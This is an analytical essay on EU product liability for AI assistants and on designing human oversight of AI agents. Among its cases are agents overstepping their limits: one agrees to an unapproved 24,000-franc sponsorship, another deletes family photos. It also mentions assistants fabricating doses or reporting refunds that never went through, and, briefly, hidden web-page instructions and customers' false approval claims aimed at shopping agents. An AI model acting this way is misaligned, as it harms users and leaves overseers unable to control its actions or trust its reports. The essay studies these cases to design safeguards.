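A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This single test covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, which American law tests separately. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use or misuse it, and who its users are, for example whether they are children.

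The word "entitled" limits how far disclaimers can protect a developer. Most users now know that chatbots make things up, but the court asks how much safety they are entitled to expect, which may be more than they actually expect. The European Parliament and Council also stated that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so Gemini's lower rate of false answers would be evidence against a rival model but would not on its own prove it defective. The directive does not list the cost of prevention among the factors for judging defectiveness, although the list is open-ended. A European court could therefore award compensation to the four patients a year whom the medicine assistant's dose checker failed to protect, on the ground that the public is entitled to correct doses even from a developer that took every worthwhile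 precaution.

The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Most assistants have fixed weights, but the rule also covers products that "acquire new features", and a court could apply those words to an assistant's saved notes. The developer could then be liable for harm the assistant caused because of those notes.

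Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. But software developers keep control of their products for as long as they can send updates. During that time, they cannot use this defence for defects that come from the software itself, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an April update causes an assistant to make mistakes about doses, the developer is liable even though the version it launched in January was sound.

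The rule on missing updates is less clear. The binding article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", while the explanatory text is mostly about security holes. If medical authorities lowered a recommended dose in June and an assistant still recommended the old one in September, a patient harmed by it would want the article read broadly enough to cover updates to medical information.

Developers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence will seldom help developers with confident fabrication, because they publish research on it. It might have helped with the first break-ins by AI agents, but the relevant knowledge includes anything discovered while the developer still controls the product. Member states can restrict the defence. Finland excludes it and Germany largely keeps it, according to Reed Smith's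 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Getting the developer's records

Suppose an assistant tells a user to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and the user ends up in hospital. The saved conversation and the hospital's report should be enough to make a claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and update records, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can make the developer present the material in a form an outsider can understand, and can protect trade secrets. The developer can ask for the user's evidence too, including the rest of the conversation.

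The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Lacking the means to keep logs that the law requires is one example.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

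If no law requires a developer to keep logs, a developer that has deleted them may avoid the first presumption, because it only has to disclose evidence it has. The third presumption may not help claimants much with fabrication either, because a confidently stated wrong dose looks just like a right one.

Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

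Another presumption, which seems designed for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The user then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The user doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes the case hard to prove. Suppose an expert estimates a 65% chance that a faulty update caused the false dose. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim, but under this rule it could presume the link and leave the developer to rebut it.

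Businesses are nervous about the presumptions, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Countries may also apply them differently. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use milder words for the difficulty of proof a claimant must show, which could make the presumptions easier to use there. The directive does not clearly allow this milder wording.

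### A false dose, deleted files and an invented tax rule

The directive limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

The wrong dose caused an injury, so the user can claim medical costs and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The court may reduce the award if the user was careless, for instance by ignoring the leaflet in the box. If the losses come to €12,000 and the court puts a quarter of the blame on the user, the developer pays €9,000. The developer may still object that the assistant only supplied information.

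Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and it deletes ten years of family photos. If a specialist can restore them for €900, the user can claim that sum. If the photos are also in a free backup, the user usually has no loss to claim. The user has a good argument that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, unless they had approved the list of files to delete.

If the agent also deletes a spreadsheet that the user kept for both household bills and freelance work, the user cannot claim compensation for it, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. Property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. So if a defective product set fire to the user's laptop, the user could claim for the laptop but not for the spreadsheet on it. The lawmakers justify the stricter rule for data by citing the risk of too many lawsuits.

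In the third case, an assistant invents a tax deduction. The user claims it, and the tax office later demands €2,000 in unpaid tax and a €400 penalty. The user owed the €2,000 anyway, so the assistant has cost them €400. They cannot recover the €400 under the directive, however defective the assistant was, because it is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury, damaged property or lost data. The lost wages in the first case are recoverable because they follow from an injury.

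The same exclusion would bar claims for Moffatt's air fare and the $900 monitor. The directive does not impose liability for discrimination either, so it would not have helped Mobley. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they will bear any losses themselves if they give an AI agent their bank login. It also notes that the directive does not cover such losses.

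One argument for excluding financial loss is that a developer's liability for one type of mistake could be very large. If an assistant invents a tax rule and 100,000 people who follow it each pay a €400 penalty, the developer would owe €40 million without the exclusion. But the developer could have prevented the mistake more cheaply than 100,000 users could, and the exclusion removes the claims that people who use assistants mainly for paperwork and shopping are most likely to have.

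### The horseradish column

It is unclear how the directive applies to the false dose. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product. Courts can use recitals as guidance but are not bound by them.

The idea has a precedent in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction.

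The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It classed the advice as a service, which the 1985 law did not cover. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that defectiveness depends on characteristics inherent in the product, and the Court described the advice as "unrelated to the printed newspaper" (*Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered*). *Product Liability for Information products?* accepts the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

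### Whether an answer is information

A developer could argue that a chatbot's false dose is no different from the horseradish column, since in both cases somebody reads a sentence, believes it and acts on it. The directive would not cover the chatbot's answer if a publisher put it in an e-book, and it would be odd for the same words to create strict liability when they appear in a chat window. The developer could add that the program produced text, as it was designed to do.

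The injured user could reply that the software itself produced the false dose, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice. The answer came from the model's weights and its developer's training choices, which are characteristics inherent in the product. The lawmakers also recognised that software can cause damage "through its execution", and an assistant executes by generating answers.

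Other parts of the directive support the user. They treat live traffic data as a component of a navigation system, although the data is information. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire can be defective, although it only failed to inform anybody. Psychological injury counts as damage, and software mostly causes it through what people see and read on a screen. If the exclusion covered everything a program displays, these rules would lose much of their purpose.

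The user's view seems stronger to me when the software introduces the error. If an assistant finds a page that recommends two to five minutes and changes it to hours, the software has failed. If it accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake, the case is much closer to *Krone*. An answer that the model produces from its weights, without consulting a source, is harder to classify, but no outside author wrote that dose, so it is more natural to treat it as part of how the software works.

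The exclusion matters less when an assistant does more than inform its user, for example by deleting photos or setting an insulin pump to the wrong rate. Developers may therefore face stricter liability for an assistant that makes a mistake itself than for one that persuades its user to make the same mistake.

### Progress in the member states

Reed Smith found that by late summer 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9 and let consumers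 claim for lost data.

Austria, where *Krone* began, is behind schedule in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that public consultation on the Austrian draft ended on November 12, and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

Delay matters because a directive generally gives people no direct claim against a private company. If an assistant injures somebody in a country that has missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the victim may have to seek compensation from the state.

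### Claims left to national fault rules

The user who paid the tax penalty needs a different kind of claim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. It could have helped companies as well as individuals and covered financial loss where national law allowed. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

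The withdrawal left such claims to national law. The user can sue for breach of contract, if the developer's terms leave room for a claim, or try to prove, without the help of an EU presumption, that the developer was careless and that this caused the penalty. The outcome may also depend on the country, since German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss from carelessness outside a contract, while French law allows compensation more readily. A company whose systems an AI agent has damaged also has to rely on national law.

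In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison is a poor argument for a new law, because the 2024 directive already covers injuries at home from defective products. Her demand for rules that also cover testing and development is better justified, because break-ins during tests mostly harm companies, whose losses the directive does not cover.

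Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But a fine under the Act does not repay the user's €400. The Act can help people with a product claim, because breaking one of its safety requirements can lead a court to presume a defect. That help is partly delayed, however, because the EU has postponed a core part of the Act.

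## What the mismatches imply for the design of oversight

Article 14, in the postponed part of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

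An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, delayed Article 14 until December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside Article 14. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

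Article 14 assumes that a well-informed person with the power to reject a bad answer will usually do so. Experiments on doctors give some reason to doubt this.

### Doctors and persuasive citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

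In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The fall from 92% to 35% is hard to dismiss, even though the numbers are small and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from harder questions. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the overall gain may have come from taking a second look.

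These physicians committed to their own answers before they saw the machine's, which is a popular remedy, and 15 of the 23 still gave up a correct answer. A warning about automation bias might not have helped much either. Instead of deferring blindly, they looked at a source, thought it supported the machine's answer and changed their minds, which is roughly what we want a careful reviewer to do.

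Explanations have not solved the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that doctors are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. But the citation results suggest that a justification can make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

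How far these results apply to other professions is uncertain. Recruiters may find errors harder to spot than doctors do, because they rarely learn whether an applicant they rejected would have been good at the job. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, gives the example of X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software. X0PA keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains them to recognise applicants whom its AI agents may misjudge, such as those with unusual careers. The training is sensible, but recruiters who look only at the top-ranked applicants will never apply it to those ranked lower.

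### Matching the check to the mistake

A model writes false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reviewer can tell little about an answer's accuracy from how it reads. To check the facts, the reviewer needs to compare the answer with a source the model did not write. The reviewer still needs to read the whole answer for questions of judgment, such as whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful.

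Checking each source can help a reviewer catch wrong answers, though not all of them. The assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer thought that a source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the physicians judged only about 61% of the individual sources supportive, so a long list of references is weak evidence by itself. Software that displayed the exact passage it relied on would probably help, since a reviewer who has to search a 20-page guideline is more likely to settle for a source that looks relevant.

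Automated checks work best where a reliable record exists. Software can confirm that a case is in a database, that a dose is within the permitted range or that a customer bought a product, and it can check every answer at almost no cost. These checks can't assess the quality of an argument. A second language model can attempt that, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so it is safer to use the second model to flag doubtful answers than to approve them.

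Random sampling is poor at finding a particular error, as in the 40-citation example. It is reasonable as the main check only when each mistake does little harm and the organisation cares mostly about average quality.

These methods work best together. An organisation can run automated checks on everything, ask people to compare important answers with their sources, and then sample the finished work to estimate how many errors the first two steps missed.

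### Corrections that outlast the conversation

A supervisor can tell a trainee once to stop refunding delivery charges on partial returns. With an AI assistant, somebody has to decide where to store the correction. A saved note is the easiest option but often unreliable, as the tests of memory features showed. A standing instruction is always in the context window, but the model may still misapply it. The strongest option is to have the surrounding software calculate refunds without the delivery charge. IMDA similarly prefers fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, especially for risky actions.

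Whichever method the organisation chooses, it should keep a list of corrections outside the model. Each entry should record the original mistake, the right result, the fix, and the name of whoever approved it. The organisation can then turn each entry into a test and rerun all the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the connected software changes.

Each test needs several runs because a chatbot may answer the same question, such as one about bereavement fares, differently each time. Somebody also has to remove corrections that no longer apply. If the shop starts refunding delivery charges next year, the old test will fail an assistant that describes the new policy correctly.

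A version record lists which model, instructions, tools and documents an AI system was using at any given time. Without it, nobody can tell whether last month's good results still apply to this month's system. People who can find out about changes should be responsible for keeping the record. At the consultancy PwC in Singapore, the team that built an AI system for drafting reports watches for model changes and manages updates, instead of leaving this to the staff who use the system.

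### The log as evidence

The same records can help a court. Yao proposes using the interaction log as the main evidence of where an AI agent departed from its instructions. The log would be a complete, timestamped record of what the user asked, what the agent wrote, which tools it used, what it was allowed to do and what anyone approved.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

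Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

- Did a person set a goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to others without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the user set a goal and sponsorship was a recognisable way to reach it, but he never approved a large payment. Yao therefore treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end. The developer or deployer may be liable if the system let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for approval. The user would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

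Like the objective tests that Ayres and Balkin propose, this approach doesn't depend on what the agent intended. The tool requests, permissions and approvals in the log show what happened. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence, and IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The log also can't show what the user meant by a vague request.

A bigger difficulty is that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the log. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the company when records are missing or selective, or make it disprove fault. That gives companies a reason to keep good records, provided the penalty for a missing log is worse than what the log would have revealed. The agent should not have permission to edit the log. Complete logs may also contain private conversations that an opponent can demand, as Heppner discovered, so companies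 need rules on who can read them and how long to keep them.

### Limits for an agent that fears nothing

A human assistant about to spend $31,000 of someone else's money will usually hesitate, partly for fear of losing the job. An AI agent doesn't have that reason to stop, so the system around it has to restrain it. The simplest way is to give the agent few permissions. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them can't make a bad payment, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

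IMDA calls for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that names the employee records the agent can read and caps the total transfer, which limits the damage if the agent miscalculates. The agent never receives the bank account numbers.

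The framework recommends human approval before any action an organisation can't undo, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. If the approver is unavailable, the system should block the action by default.

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, applies similar rules. By default, it can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains the command in plain language. This helps users who can't read the command, but if the same model writes the command and the explanation, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

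Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. In October it also published a starter kit for testing AI agents (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). The government is also introducing an accreditation scheme for firms that do such testing (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026).

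Singapore's framework gives more practical advice than Article 14 on the problems AI agents cause, including approvals before an act, version changes and signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Article 14 requires something like a stop button, which is useful during a long task but too late for a payment that takes half a second. It also allows oversight measures built into the system, and other parts of the Act deal with logs and testing. However, the EU's rules will be binding and breaking them can lead to fines, while Singapore's framework is only guidance. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys AI agents, whereas Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which would probably exclude an ordinary shop's refund agent.

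### Penalties for those who can prevent the harm

Penalties should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm, so that they have a reason to set limits well. For an AI agent, that will often be more than one company. The deployer chooses the task and the permissions, while the developer controls the training and usually the updates. A payment company may decide whether a spending cap is possible. California's AB 316 stops all of them from blaming the AI's autonomy but leaves courts to divide the loss.

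A contract can divide liability for an assistant's errors between the deployer and the developer in advance. For instance, the deployer could pay for errors that its own tests should have caught, and the developer for errors caused by an update it didn't announce. Such a clause also gives the developer a reason to announce updates.

Yao suggests that insurers restore some of the incentive that insurance removes by charging less for systems with approval steps and good logs. An insurer that offers this discount also has a reason to inspect the logs. Leaving the company to pay the first part of each loss would have a similar effect on its incentive.

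### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI agent to handle them. It could sort them much as Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, Dayos considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Dayos's agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the riskiest 10%.

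| Request | Share | The agent's power | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, within the returns period, and the warehouse has scanned the item | 70% | Pays the refund | Audit of 300 a month |
| $50 to $500, no scan, an exception to the policy, or a likely refusal | 25% | Drafts a decision | An employee approves or rejects it |
| Over $500, suspected fraud, or a claim of injury | 5% | Passes the request on | An employee handles it |

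A refund is a payment, and the shop is unlikely to get the money back, so a strict reading of Singapore's list would require a person to approve every refund. But the framework also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, which is sensible here because the loss on a small refund is limited.

The $50 limit alone is easy to get around, because the agent could split a $400 refund into eight payments. The payment system should therefore enforce several limits that the agent can't change: one refund per item, no refund larger than what the customer paid, refunds only to the original card, and no more than $7,000 of automatic refunds a day. If the average automatic refund is $20, the shop pays about $4,700 on a normal day, so the daily limit leaves room for busy periods while capping the damage from a serious failure.

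Customers will try to persuade the agent that a manager has already approved their refund. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, Christoph Busch warns of a related trick, in which instructions hidden in web pages mislead shopping agents. The defence in both cases is to check a record that the customer can't write. The payment system checks for the warehouse scan, so the refund doesn't depend on whether the model accepts the customer's claim.

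The agent can also harm customers by confidently making things up. It might invent a returns deadline, much as Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund rule, or report a refund that never went through. The shop can reduce this risk by showing the policy's own wording whenever the agent mentions a rule, and by letting only the payment system send refund confirmations. The agent also has no power to refuse anyone a refund, because an audit of paid refunds would miss the people it wrongly turned away.

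For each request, the log records the customer's messages, the order, the rule applied, the versions of the model and its instructions, the scan, the payment confirmation, and the name of any employee who approved the refund. Suppose the developer replaces the model on June 3, and on June 20 the audit finds that the agent has been refunding delivery charges on partial returns by mistake. The shop has made about 4,000 automatic refunds since the change. If a tenth of those were for partial returns, each with a $6 delivery charge, the mistake has cost $2,400. The shop uses the log to find the affected orders, corrects the calculation in its software, and adds the case to the tests for the next update.

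The head of customer service is the responsible person. They can lower the limits, switch the agent off and assign more staff to reviews, and they see the audit results and complaints. A deputy has the same powers during holidays. If the contract requires the developer to announce updates and the developer didn't do so, the shop can ask it for the $2,400. If the shop received notice and skipped its tests, the shop bears the loss.

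### When approval becomes a formality

An employee who has approved 400 correct drafts in a row may approve the next one without reading it. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them automatically, but has not tested how often this happens. IMDA proposes watching for reviewers who rarely reject anything and reviewers who decide very quickly. Both signs are easy to measure but ambiguous, because a reviewer who rejects 1% of drafts might be careless, or the agent might be right 99% of the time.

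The shop could measure how often its reviewer catches errors by occasionally inserting a draft it knows is wrong, with the payment blocked. Suppose it inserts 20 a month and the reviewer catches 14, or 70%. If the reviewer also rejected 35 of the agent's own faulty drafts, the agent probably produced about 50, and about 15 got through. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers should know about the practice, which may help keep them alert.

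This kind of evidence would strengthen Article 14 as well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive measurements of whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the employee has a reject button, while an experiment with planted errors would show whether the employee uses it to reject them. That experiment takes very little work for a refund agent. It takes more in medicine or hiring, because testers must construct realistic errors and make sure they never affect a real person.

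Asking for fewer approvals also helps, because extra requests make the reviews of important ones worse. In the example, the employee reviews about 120 drafts a working day, which takes four hours at two minutes each. If the shop sent every request to the same employee, they would have about 480 a day and one minute for each in an eight-hour shift.

### Blame without control

A named approver is convenient for a company that wants someone to blame. Suppose a software fault wrongly puts a green tick next to "item returned", and the reviewer sees only that tick and the agent's draft. The reviewer approves the refund and the shop loses $400. Disciplining the reviewer would be unfair, and it wouldn't prevent the next loss because the fault would remain.

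Singapore's framework holds accountable both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents. It also recommends measures to make the overseer's job realistic, such as short, clear requests for approval and reviewers with enough expertise to judge them. But a company could misuse the framework by quoting the sentence about accountability and ignoring the rest.

It is fair to blame a reviewer for an error only if they had the information, time and skill to notice it and the authority to reject the work. The lawyers who signed filings with invented cases generally had all of these, since they could have looked up the cases and refused to file. An employee given two minutes and a green tick has much less control, and a manager who set a target of 480 approvals a day should answer for most of what goes wrong.

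Punishment can also distort the reviewer's decisions. If the shop penalises wrong approvals and never notices wrong refusals, a sensible reviewer will refuse doubtful requests, including some from honest customers. The audit should therefore include a sample of refusals.

### When checking costs more than the AI saves

In one trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer than doctors without it. A hospital might gladly accept that tradeoff, but a business that bought the AI to save time would be disappointed.

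In the refund example, the saving depends heavily on which checks the shop chooses. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a month, and staff who cost $30 an hour need six minutes for each. Without AI, the shop spends $30,000 a month. The agent costs 20 cents a request, or $2,000 a month. If an employee also spends five minutes rechecking every case, the total is $27,000, a saving of only 10% before the cost of building the system. If each check takes the full six minutes, the total rises to $32,000, which is more than the shop would spend without AI.

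With the three levels of risk, the shop pays $2,000 for the agent, $2,500 for approvals, $1,500 for the requests that employees handle and $600 for the audit at four minutes a case, or $6,600 in all. If 1% of the automatic refunds are wrong, they add $1,400, for a total of $8,000. The shop saves $22,000 a month by accepting about 70 small errors.

Review also becomes less cost-effective as the AI improves. Suppose each review costs $1, the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors. Reviewing 1,000 cases then costs $1,000 and catches about 33 errors, at roughly $31 each. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases, and a less attentive reviewer catches 30% of those errors, the same $1,000 catches three errors, at about $333 each. At that price, the shop should stop reviewing $20 refunds. A hospital should still pay $333 to catch a dangerous dose, but it may do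 better to spend the money on an automatic check against a drug database.

A person should do the job when a mistake would be serious, software can't detect it, and a proper check takes as long as the work, because using the AI then saves no time. Dayos has reached a similar conclusion for now about security changes and updates to live systems, though it plans to reconsider as safeguards improve.
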